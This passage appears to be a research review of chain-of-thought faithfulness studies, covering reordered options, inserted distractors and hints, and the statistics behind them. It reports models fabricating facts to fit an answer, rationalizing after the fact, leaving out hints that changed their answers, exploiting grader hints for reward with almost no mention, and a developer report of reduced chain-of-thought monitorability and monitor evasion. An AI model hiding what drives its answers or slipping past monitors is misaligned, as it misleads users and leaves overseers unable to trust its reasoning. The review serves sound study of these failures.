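Reordering changes recent models' answers less often, at least on easy tasks. When *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the model's answer changed on 0% to 2.4% of items in three small classification tests. Its accuracy was above 96%, so position could have had little effect. In another recent study, cited in *Bits or permutations?*, Tamba could detect a position bias only in models with an accuracy of roughly 60% to 95%.

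These results cover which option a model chose, not the reasons it gave. A coherent explanation has to change when the choice does. For example, if a model's answer to the apple question changes from "9" to "29", its explanation must leave out the lunch or explain it away. An explanation that rules out the options one by one may also change its order when the options are reordered, even if every reason stays the same. An experimenter has to compare the explanations themselves to find out whether a model changes its facts to suit a different answer.

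### Asking a comparison both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, made this comparison with pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Unlike the other edits in this section, swapping X and Y reverses the correct answer, but the relevant facts stay the same. Stable explanations should therefore give the same sizes for both questions and reach opposite answers.

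The researchers built 4,834 pairs of questions about facts such as book lengths, film release dates and the locations of places. They chose fairly obscure items and used a language model to filter out ambiguous questions. Each of 16 models answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, reasoning step by step before a final yes or no.

Suppose a model answers yes to "Is X larger than Y?" with probability p. If the order of the names has no effect, it should answer yes to "Is Y larger than X?" with probability 1 − p. Over ten runs of each question, the expected number of yeses is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10, whatever the value of p. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as contradictory if at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same and the model also leaned towards that answer on similar questions. Ten yeses to one question and five to the other would meet the first condition, so the model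 doesn't have to contradict itself every time.

The table shows the nine models with the most contradictory pairs. The last three columns show the share of these pairs that a language model judged to have each pattern. A pair can have more than one pattern.

| Model | Contradictory pairs | Facts change | Argument changes | Reasoning stays the same, final answer doesn't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
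| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51% | 78% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 45% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 28% | 46% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% | 19% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.25% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% | 76% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 88% | 41% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14% | 8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68% | 22% | 32% |

The rates for the other models were 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o, 0.45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.37% for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 0.04% with a short reasoning budget and 0.25% with a long one. With the long budget, it sometimes made up reasons for its answers to questions it had otherwise declined.

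The last column of the table describes a different problem from the other two. In most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contradictory pairs, the explanation was stable but the final yes or no did not follow from it. In almost all of Qwen 32B's pairs, the facts stated in the explanation changed. The language model that sorted the pairs into these patterns agreed only moderately with a second judge, so the percentages are approximate.

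A change of argument can be subtle. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning correctly placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In another pair of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning sometimes stated that American ZIP codes rise from west to east and, when the question was reversed, sometimes stated that they rise from east to west.

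The very low rates call for caution. A model that guessed at random would reach 15 matching answers in a given direction on about 2% of pairs. To check for such flukes, the researchers collected 100 responses per question for the contradictory pairs of eight models with low rates, and on average 76% of these pairs still met the criteria. Ambiguity is harder to rule out. One of the researchers judged about 2% of the filtered pairs to be ambiguous, more than the share of contradictory pairs in many of the models. But ambiguity can't account for most of GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% rate, which barely fell (to 12.81%) when the model could answer "N/A".

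### Two yeses that cannot both be right

One of the pairs asks Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare two novels, Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* and Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves*.

| Question | Stated lengths | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *The Great Hunt* longer? | *The Great Hunt* 800 pages, *House of Leaves* 700 | 800 > 700 | Yes |
| Is *House of Leaves* longer? | *House of Leaves* 700 pages, *The Great Hunt* 600 | 700 > 600 | Yes |

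Each explanation is coherent, and its answer follows from its numbers. But the first yes requires *The Great Hunt* to have more pages than *House of Leaves*, and the second requires the reverse. Both can't be true, so at least one answer is wrong, in this case the first. Page counts vary between editions, but a fair comparison has to use the same edition of each book in both answers.

The model gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of its ten replies to the first question and about 600 in all ten replies to the second, while its figure for *House of Leaves* stayed at around 700. The order of the names therefore affected the stated facts. Neither explanation mentions this influence, and a user who asked only one of the questions would see no sign of it.

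The mechanism behind this influence is less clear. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the model often leans towards an answer first and then finds facts to fit, which they call implicit post-hoc rationalization. They acknowledge that the wording might instead change which facts the model recalls, which would then determine the answer. In that case, the model might recall 800 pages when *The Great Hunt* comes first and then compare the numbers as it describes. Its explanation would give the wrong page count but describe the comparison accurately.

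Some of their evidence favours rationalization. In a median of 18% of contradictory pairs, the model changed its argument without changing its facts, which differences in recall can't explain. They also trained a simple statistical model on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before it began to reason, to predict how often Llama would answer yes to each type of question. The best version accounted for about 67% of the variation on types of question it had not seen. This suggests that the lean towards yes or no is partly present before the explanation, but not that the lean causes any particular answer.

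Another case shows how a model can fill a gap in its knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, almost always answered yes when asked whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran* (25 of 25 runs), and also when asked the reverse (23 of 25). It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 and placed the other film before or after that year, whichever supported a yes. When asked only for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model replied that it didn't know if extended reasoning was off, but gave dates from 1987 to 2013 if it was on. It expressed some uncertainty in 32% of its reasoning texts for the comparison, but never in the final replies.

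Even here, we can't tell from the contradiction which of the two explanations is unfaithful, or whether both are. The model may have leaned towards yes in both cases, and in one of them yes would have been the right answer. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore call the pair "unfaithful" and say that they measure behaviour rather than internal computation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reported further mismatches between reasoning and behaviour in Qwen3-8B. In some of them, the chain of thought contained no false reason, but a reader still could not have predicted the model's choice from it.

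## Inserting irrelevant content

A distractor leaves the original facts of a question in place, so a model can solve the problem exactly as before. Its explanation may reasonably change, though, because a chain of thought can mention that the added detail doesn't matter, as a person might. If we add the sentence "Four of the new apples are small" to the apple question, a model can treat that sentence in three ways.

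| Treatment | Chain of thought | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 |
| Mentions and dismisses it | The size of the apples makes no difference. 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 |
| Builds it into a step | 23 − 20 = 3. Without the small apples, 6 − 4 = 2. Then 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 |

The answer doesn't always show which of these happened. If a model adds the 2 large apples and then the 4 small ones to the 3 left after lunch, it has used the distractor in its reasoning but still gets 9.

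A similarity score can also fail to distinguish a sound chain from a wrong one. Suppose an experimenter compares each chain with the original using the step-matching score S. In the chain with an extra remark dismissing the distractor, two steps match perfectly and the remark scores 0.1, so S is 0.82. In the chain that wrongly leaves out the small apples, the three steps might score 1, 0.3 and 0.7, for an S of 0.75. Because these values are close, someone has to check how each chain uses the added sentence.

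### Extra sentences in word problems

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, the best-known test of this kind. It consists of many versions of 100 grade-school word problems, each with an irrelevant sentence added. A question about Lucy's bank balance might also mention Maria's rent. The added sentences vary in whether they are on the same topic as the problem, whether they use a name similar to one in it, and whether their number is of a similar size. Accuracy fell sharply, but majority voting and telling the model to ignore irrelevant information both helped.

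Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made the added material harder to dismiss by having it sound relevant without affecting the answer. In one of their GSM-NoOp problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on GSM-NoOp fell by up to 65%.

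Critics have raised statistical objections to *GSM-Symbolic*, which compares accuracy on sets of 100 questions. If a model gets 80% of such questions right on average, its accuracy on one set has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, from chance alone. The difference between two independent sets has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a drop of a few points may be due to chance. This is a serious problem for the paper's experiments that changed only names and numbers, where many of the differences were small, but chance can't explain the largest losses on GSM-NoOp.

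A better objection to GSM-NoOp is that the added clause may change how the problem reads. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a reader might suspect that the small kiwis shouldn't count. The edit could therefore be a 1 rather than a 0 on the strength scale from the first section. Subtracting five is still a mistake, since the question asks for all the kiwis, but a more understandable one than adding Maria's rent to Lucy's balance.

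*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev et al., 2025) describes CatAttack, which adds sentences unrelated to the problem, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The researchers searched for sentences that made a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3, fail at mathematics, then tried them on reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They report that such sentences made a wrong answer over 300% more likely. This increase is relative, so a rise from 1% to 4% would count as 300%, and most answers could still be right. One of the added sentences asked whether the answer might be around 175, which is a hint rather than a distractor (see the next section).

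All three studies mainly measured answers. In arithmetic, a wrong answer can still reveal something about the explanation, since 185 is what a model gets by subtracting the five kiwis from 190. But this doesn't work when a model makes an unrelated error, or considers the distractor but still answers correctly.

Synthetic problems make such errors easier to tell apart. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated word problems from graphs that specify how each quantity depends on the others, and inserted distractors at chosen points. They found that irrelevant context affected both the path a model took through the problem and the accuracy of its arithmetic. In the problem with the small apples, 6 − 4 = 2 would be a path error. A model that ignored the apples' size but wrote 23 − 20 = 4 would have made an arithmetic error, even though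 its explanation never mentions the distractor.

### Random documents, old chats and look-alike passages

Newer models also lose accuracy when the prompt contains much longer distractors. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets. They ran every question without a distractor and with each of three kinds:

- a random document
- a random conversation between a user and a chatbot
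- a "hard negative", a passage that a language model wrote to resemble material for that particular question without helping to answer it.

Each condition had 2,766 examples after the removal of distractors that might have helped. The table shows the results on AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems from 2025.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
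|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 56.0% | 46.2% | 47.3% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |

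Adding a random document lowered every model's score by at least 6 points. With only 30 problems, 6 points is about two problems, so the individual differences are uncertain. However, all 21 scores with a distractor are below the corresponding score without one. These models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

Hard negatives lowered scores much more on tasks where the model has to find the answer in documents. On one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% without a distractor, 81% with a random document and 33% with a hard negative. Some of this drop may be due to passages that suggested a particular wrong answer. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the problem, but a passage can get through that filter and still point to a wrong answer, which would make it a hint in this report's terms.

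The abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". That figure comes from the weakest model in the table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average over the 11 datasets fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. The averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest scores, and this model's score on a customer-service task fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a loss of 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean fell by 38%.

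Lee and colleagues also argue that random content alone can undermine a model's alignment, meaning its adherence to intended values and behaviour. For example, gpt-oss-120b fell from 84.7% to 49.5% with random documents on a test of whether models express a wish to survive. Their main examples, from a test of social bias called BBQ, support the claim less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%, but the results table lists the lower scores under hard negatives. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0% and 87.0%.

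### Longer reasoning about similar distractors

Besides scoring answers, the researchers measured the length of the reasoning. They used embeddings to rate how closely each distractor resembled its question, then sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the chains of thought grew longer. Longer prompts do not explain the longer reasoning, because output length had a weak negative correlation with distractor length.

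Lee and colleagues infer that the models spend extra steps checking whether similar-looking passages are relevant. This would explain why the chains are longer, and it fits the second and third treatments in the apple example, where the distractor adds a step. But we can't tell from length alone whether a chain examined a passage and rejected it or relied on it. The most similar group probably also contains mostly hard negatives, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from similarity itself.

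They conclude that more reasoning makes performance worse when distractors are present. The results show that longer chains are correlated with lower accuracy, but not that one causes the other. A confusing passage could both prolong the reasoning and lead to the wrong answer. To test the effect of length, an experimenter would have to give the same model different reasoning budgets for the same question with the same distractors.

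In another test, the researchers gave the models up to ten hard negatives per question and measured entropy, which is higher when the probabilities of the possible next tokens are more evenly spread. Entropy rose with the number of hard negatives. Chains of thought therefore probably vary more between runs of the same prompt when it contains hard negatives, which is another reason to measure the resampling baseline on the edited question as well as the original.

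Lee and colleagues also examined attention weights in Qwen3-4B-Thinking on simple arithmetic problems. One problem is about a cat and a dog but adds a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. The model gave these irrelevant details more attention when its answer was wrong. As they acknowledge, a model may attend to a distractor to dismiss it, so the attention weights alone don't show how it used the information.

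### A reward for using the right passage

Prompting rarely made the models more robust, and fine-tuning them on example answers usually made them worse. Reinforcement learning worked better. Because the usual reward depends only on the final answer, Lee and colleagues added a second one, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). The model has to write the helpful information, copied or paraphrased, between two markers in its chain of thought. A judge model compares this text with the passage the model should have used and gives the reward if they match.

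The table shows average scores with hard negatives for the three models they trained.

| Model | Before training | Reward for answers only | With RARE added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE adds about two points for each model, and most of the gain for the two smaller models comes from the ordinary reward. The paper reports a far larger benefit for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 before training to 55.5 with RARE. However, the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is about 44.6, so the true gain is probably 25% rather than the stated 55%. A score of 44.6 would still exceed the 38.1 achieved with the ordinary reward.

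The share of distracted chains of thought also fell steadily during training with RARE. This is direct evidence that the explanations changed, which most studies of distractors don't provide. But the reward checks only what the model quotes, so a model could learn to quote the right passage but reach its answer another way. The higher accuracy makes it less likely that the model learned only to do this, but it doesn't show that each quotation contributed to the answer.

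### Distractors in pictures

Models that take images as well as text have the same problem. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added true but irrelevant labels to pictures and recorded both the answers and whether the models mentioned the label. One puzzle shows the equation 2005 − 205 = 1300 + a butterfly, and the model must find the number that the butterfly hides, which is 500. The added label is a red circle around 205 with the note "= 200 + 5", which might lead a careless solver to copy 205 as the answer.

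GPT-5.5 designed most of the additions and an image generator drew them. People then checked the results and kept 506 of the 800 original problems. GPT-5.5 also had to give a specific wrong answer that the label might lead to, so some of these labels are close to hints. The table shows accuracy before and after the addition and how often the models mentioned it.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, distracted | Mentions distractor | Mentions it when right | Mentions it when wrong |
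|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base) | 80.0% | 73.7% | 19.0% | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| R1-OneVision | 71.9% | 61.3% | 25.1% | 16.1% | 39.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 81.6% | 71.9% | 21.9% | 16.8% | 35.2% |
| MMR1 | 83.4% | 75.3% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 44.0% |
| Vision-R1 | 77.1% | 66.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% | 32.6% |
| OpenVLThinker | 82.2% | 69.4% | 26.5% | 21.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct (base) | 84.8% | 83.6% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 50.6% |
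| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 38.9% | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 22.5% | 13.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 18.4% | 9.1% | 53.4% |

The five models below Qwen2.5-VL are versions of it further trained in reasoning, and Qwen3-VL-Thinking is the reasoning counterpart of Qwen3-VL-Instruct. All six reasoning models lost more accuracy than their base models. Five of the six also mentioned the distractor more often, while Vision-R1 mentioned it as often as its base. For Qwen3-VL, the difference in mentions is only 1.4 points, or about seven pictures.

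With the distracting labels, the reasoning models kept on average 5 percentage points less of their accuracy than the base models did. They kept slightly more than the base models when the researchers blurred the same 506 pictures or degraded them in other ways, so they are not simply more fragile in general.

Every model mentioned the distractor more often when its answer was wrong. Sun, Zhan and colleagues conclude that distractors often enter the reasoning and cause errors in it. Their published examples support this for individual cases, but the averages could have other explanations. A hard problem may produce both a wrong answer and a long reply that mentions everything in the picture. Reasoning models also tend to write more, which gives them more chances to mention a label. Some of the wrong answers would also have been wrong without the distractor.

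A model can also mention a distractor without being misled by it. Qwen3-VL-Instruct mentioned the distractor in 37.5% of its replies, more than any model except its reasoning counterpart, but lost only 1.2 points of accuracy. It must have dismissed most of these labels or used them harmlessly.

The researchers also report how often a model both mentioned the distractor and answered incorrectly. This rate was higher for all six reasoning models than for their base models, partly because the reasoning models were less accurate. Vision-R1's rate was 11.1%, compared with 8.9% for its base model, but the whole increase came from giving more wrong answers. Among wrong answers alone, Vision-R1 mentioned the distractor slightly less often than its base model did.

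### Right answers with wrong explanations

The studies so far look for wrong answers and then test whether the distractor caused them. In *Misaligning Reasoning with Answers* (2025; revised in February 2026 as *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*), Jiang, Xu and colleagues looked for insertions that make the explanation wrong but leave the answer right. Their method, MATCHA, first inserts random tokens into a question. It then uses the model's internal calculations to find replacements for some of those tokens that should change the explanation a lot and the answer very little. One language model checks that the question's meaning hasn't changed, and another judges whether the new explanation is correct.

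In one example, a distractor became a step in a model's explanation without affecting its answer. In the problem, Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. After several stray tokens were inserted, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gave the correct answer, 16. But its explanation treated the fragment "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with 2 balloons, calculated 9 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 18, and then flagged the mismatch with the answer.

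The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, counting only the questions it had answered correctly before the insertion. The revised version of the paper gives the same figures as the original.

| Insertion | Right answer, explanation judged right | Right answer, explanation judged wrong | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 49.1% | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Tokens chosen by MATCHA | 39.0% | 14.7% | 46.3% |

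The search therefore raised the rate of right answers with faulty explanations by 4.7 points over random insertion. Rates for the other four models on GSM8K ranged from 4.0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 17.9% for Mistral-7B. On StrategyQA, they ranged from 4.9% to 18.9%, but the questions there are yes-or-no, so a model can easily be right by chance and then give a bad reason.

The phrase "robust answers" in the revised title doesn't fit these results very well. Llama-3-8B stopped giving the right answer in 46.3% of cases, about three times as often as it kept the right answer but gave a faulty explanation. Even random tokens caused it to lose about 41% of its right answers.

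### Explanations written after the answer

Jiang and colleagues propose the decoupling hypothesis, that correct answers often come with fragile explanations that played no part in producing them. But their worked examples put the answer before the explanation, and the model did the same. An explanation that comes after the answer can't have contributed to it, so the experiment can't show that the hypothesis holds when a model reasons first.

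The format also made the task very difficult. Llama-3-8B answered only 16.1% of the GSM8K questions correctly before any insertion, or about 212 of 1,319. The similar Llama-3.1-8B got about 86% right in Cheng and colleagues' study, where it reasoned before answering. The 14.7% in the table is therefore about 31 questions, and 10.0% would be about 21. Because Llama-3-8B did not work out its answers first, the correct ones may include lucky guesses and memorized answers, which it would not be expected to explain well.

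Some of the insertions also damaged the questions. In one published example, 48 doughnuts became "4 preferred8 doughnuts", and the explanation used 4 instead of 48. In another, the words "twelve blond" appeared before a pair of 4-inch heels, and the model calculated with 12 blonde women. Human raters judged that 94% of a sample of 50 GSM8K questions kept their meaning, but a reader who saw only the damaged doughnut question might also be unsure of the number.

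It is also uncertain how many of the explanations were wrong, because GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, judged them. On samples of 50, people agreed with its verdicts 88% of the time for GSM8K, 78% for StrategyQA and 74% for SingleEq, a set of one-step arithmetic problems. MATCHA left 53.7% of the GSM8K answers correct, so if the judge wrongly rejected 12% of sound explanations, it would produce a rate of 6.4% even if every explanation were sound.

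Repeated judging could make this worse. The judge checks the explanation after the initial insertion and after each of up to five rounds of replacements, and the search stops as soon as the judge finds a fault. If the judge had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of six independent checks, it would raise at least one in 26% of cases. The checks are unlikely to be independent, though, because successive explanations may be nearly identical. The success rate also stayed at about 15% to 16% when the researchers allowed 10 or 15 rounds, so false alarms do not seem to accumulate much beyond the first five.

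Neither version of the paper reports how often the explanations are wrong when nothing is inserted, which is the most important missing figure. The judge sees the explanation of the original question only as a reference for assessing the new one, and nobody assesses the reference itself. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the 10.0% rate the random tokens caused. If 9% of the original explanations were already faulty, for example, the tokens would have added only about one percentage point. The same judge could measure the baseline by rating fresh explanations of the unedited questions.

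Explanations written after the answer still matter in practice. Jiang and colleagues mention students who have an answer key and ask a model how to reach the answer, and the balloon example shows that such an explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. But in the first version of the paper, they remark that when the reasoning comes first, a mistake in it will very likely make the answer wrong too. Reasoning models normally reason before they answer, so this remark is evidence against extending the decoupling hypothesis to them.

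## Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

When a hint changes a model's answer, the experimenter knows one reason for the change, which isn't true of a paraphrase or a distractor that favours no answer. Suppose the apple question offers 9, 19, 27 and 49 as options, and a model answers 9. The experimenter adds "A teacher thinks the answer is 27" and asks again. This time the model writes 23 − 2 = 21 and 21 + 6 = 27, and answers 27. The explanation doesn't mention the teacher, so someone who read only the explanation would think the model had misread 20 as 2.

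The full test has four steps:

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in each of these cases mentions the hint.

The mention rate is the share of explanations that mention the hint. Researchers often call it a faithfulness rate, although it covers only one of the influences on an answer.

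Adding a hint to a prompt can give stronger evidence that an explanation is incomplete than rewording the prompt can. If a model explains its answer differently after a paraphrase, both explanations may be complete, because the model may have solved the problem in two ways, and the experimenter doesn't know what the second explanation should have contained. A hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so when it changes the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention it is missing a cause. This is also easier to judge than a comparison of two chains, because the judge only has to check whether one explanation mentions the hint.

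### Answers that would have moved anyway

Some answers change when a model answers the same question again, and a few will change to the hinted option by chance. In those cases, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves nothing out, so counting them makes the mention rate too low.

Suppose an experimenter adds hints to 1,000 four-option questions. The model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the hint on 68 of them, a raw mention rate of 34%. On another 60 questions, the model switches to one of the two options that were neither its original answer nor the hinted one. The hint doesn't favour these options, so we can treat those switches as chance, at about 30 per option. If chance also caused 30 of the switches to the hinted option, the hint caused only 170, and the corrected mention rate is 68/170, or 40%.

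In general, if p is the share of answers that move to the hinted option, q the share that move to any other option, and n the number of options,

corrected rate = raw rate / (1 − q / ((n − 2)p))

In the example, this is 0.34 / (1 − 0.06 / (2 × 0.20)) = 0.40.

The formula assumes that chance changes of answer are spread evenly over the options and that the chains of thought accompanying them never mention the hint. The first assumption is especially doubtful when the hint points to the correct answer, because a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second attempt even without the hint. Rerunning the question without the hint is safer. If those reruns gave the hinted option 50 times in 1,000 instead of 30, the corrected rate would be 68/150, or 45%.

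### From "always A" to reasoning models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the demonstrations so that the correct answer was always "A". In another, the user suggested an answer in the prompt and asked what the model thought. Both kinds of hint systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

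The "always A" hint comes entirely from ordering. Each demonstration is still correct and validly reasoned, so the pattern appears only across the whole set. It is an extreme version of the runs of identical answers that Wei and colleagues suspected of biasing LaMDA.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, with a correction for chance like the one above. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a metadata tag containing an answer, and code that appeared to come from the grading program. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason for leaving it out. Models that learned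 to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. The table covers five kinds. For the sixth, Young moved the wrong option to position A, which gave the models no text to mention.

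Young evaluated the explanations in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. The second counted any chain containing a keyword such as "professor" as mentioning the hint, and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

| Content of the hint | Answers moved | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
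| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gives it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest mention rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. Almost every chain referred to the professor, but Claude classified only about half of them as relying on the professor's opinion. A chain can include an expert's agreement with its conclusion without identifying that agreement as the reason for it. Comparisons between hints therefore depend heavily on what counts as a mention.

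The overall rate was 69.7% by Claude's judgment, and the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained very little of this variation. Young did not correct the rates for chance, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

A user who reads only the final reply sees far fewer mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer, using keywords:

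| | Reply mentions the hint | Reply omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain of thought mentions it** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Chain of thought omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Young found a similar gap and calls it systematic suppression. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-120B, where a keyword appears in 93.0% of chains of thought and in none of the replies. But a reply is usually a short summary that leaves out much of the chain. To establish suppression, a researcher would have to show that replies omit hints more often than other equally important steps.

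### Underreporting in commercial models

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. When given an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2, 7.0% for Claude Opus 4 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures include trials in which the model ignored the hint, so they aren't mention rates in the sense used above. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained what GDP stands for without mentioning a tag that endorsed a wrong option. If the tag had no influence, omitting it doesn't make the explanation incomplete. Mehta also didn't compare each answer with one given without a hint, so a model that chose the hinted option might have chosen it anyway.

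Mehta considers hints about a user's opinion the most dangerous. When the prompt said that a user who is usually correct believed an answer, models chose that answer in 50 of 110 trials (45.5%) and mentioned the hint in 48 (43.6%). These two sets of trials could overlap almost completely or not at all, so models could have mentioned the hint in anywhere from 0% to 96% of the trials in which they chose the hinted answer.

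After each reply, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of trials with the ordinary instruction, the models answered that they had noticed the hints, which Mehta interprets as evidence that they deliberately left the hints out. However, the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it when asked. Mehta acknowledges that the question may have encouraged the models to answer yes.

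The results are also inconsistent. Mehta counts 317 trials in which a model followed a hint, didn't mention it and then gave a negative answer to the follow-up, but the reported confirmation rates imply only about 33 such answers. Perhaps the models in those 317 trials admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them.

In another condition, Mehta told the models to check for hints and report them. They reported hints in every trial of the main experiment, but also in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained no hint. This could be partly an artifact, because the counts came from a keyword search that included "hint". A reply such as "I see no hints in this question" would count as a false report.

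Developers have made broader statements about newer models' chains of thought. Anthropic describes the verbalized reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of its subsequent behaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor the model through its chain of thought. OpenAI notes that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them. Neither company's statement measures how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer, so they don't show whether these models do so more or less often than earlier ones.

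### Rewording the hint

The wording of a hint can affect both how often a model follows it and how often the explanation mentions it. Young found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported. One likely reason is that Young's hints were more explicit. For example, Young described the grading program in plain English, while the earlier study showed a piece of its code. Young also points to possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the wording.

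Two of Mehta's hints are more closely comparable because both appeal to expertise. When the hint cited a textbook, models mentioned it in 71.8% of trials and chose its answer in 40.9%. When it cited a domain expert, they mentioned it in 56.4% and chose its answer in 14.5%. Mehta also tried five ways of telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning. Models mentioned the hint in 30.5% to 39.5% of trials, depending on the version, but with 220 trials per version, chance could produce most of that spread.

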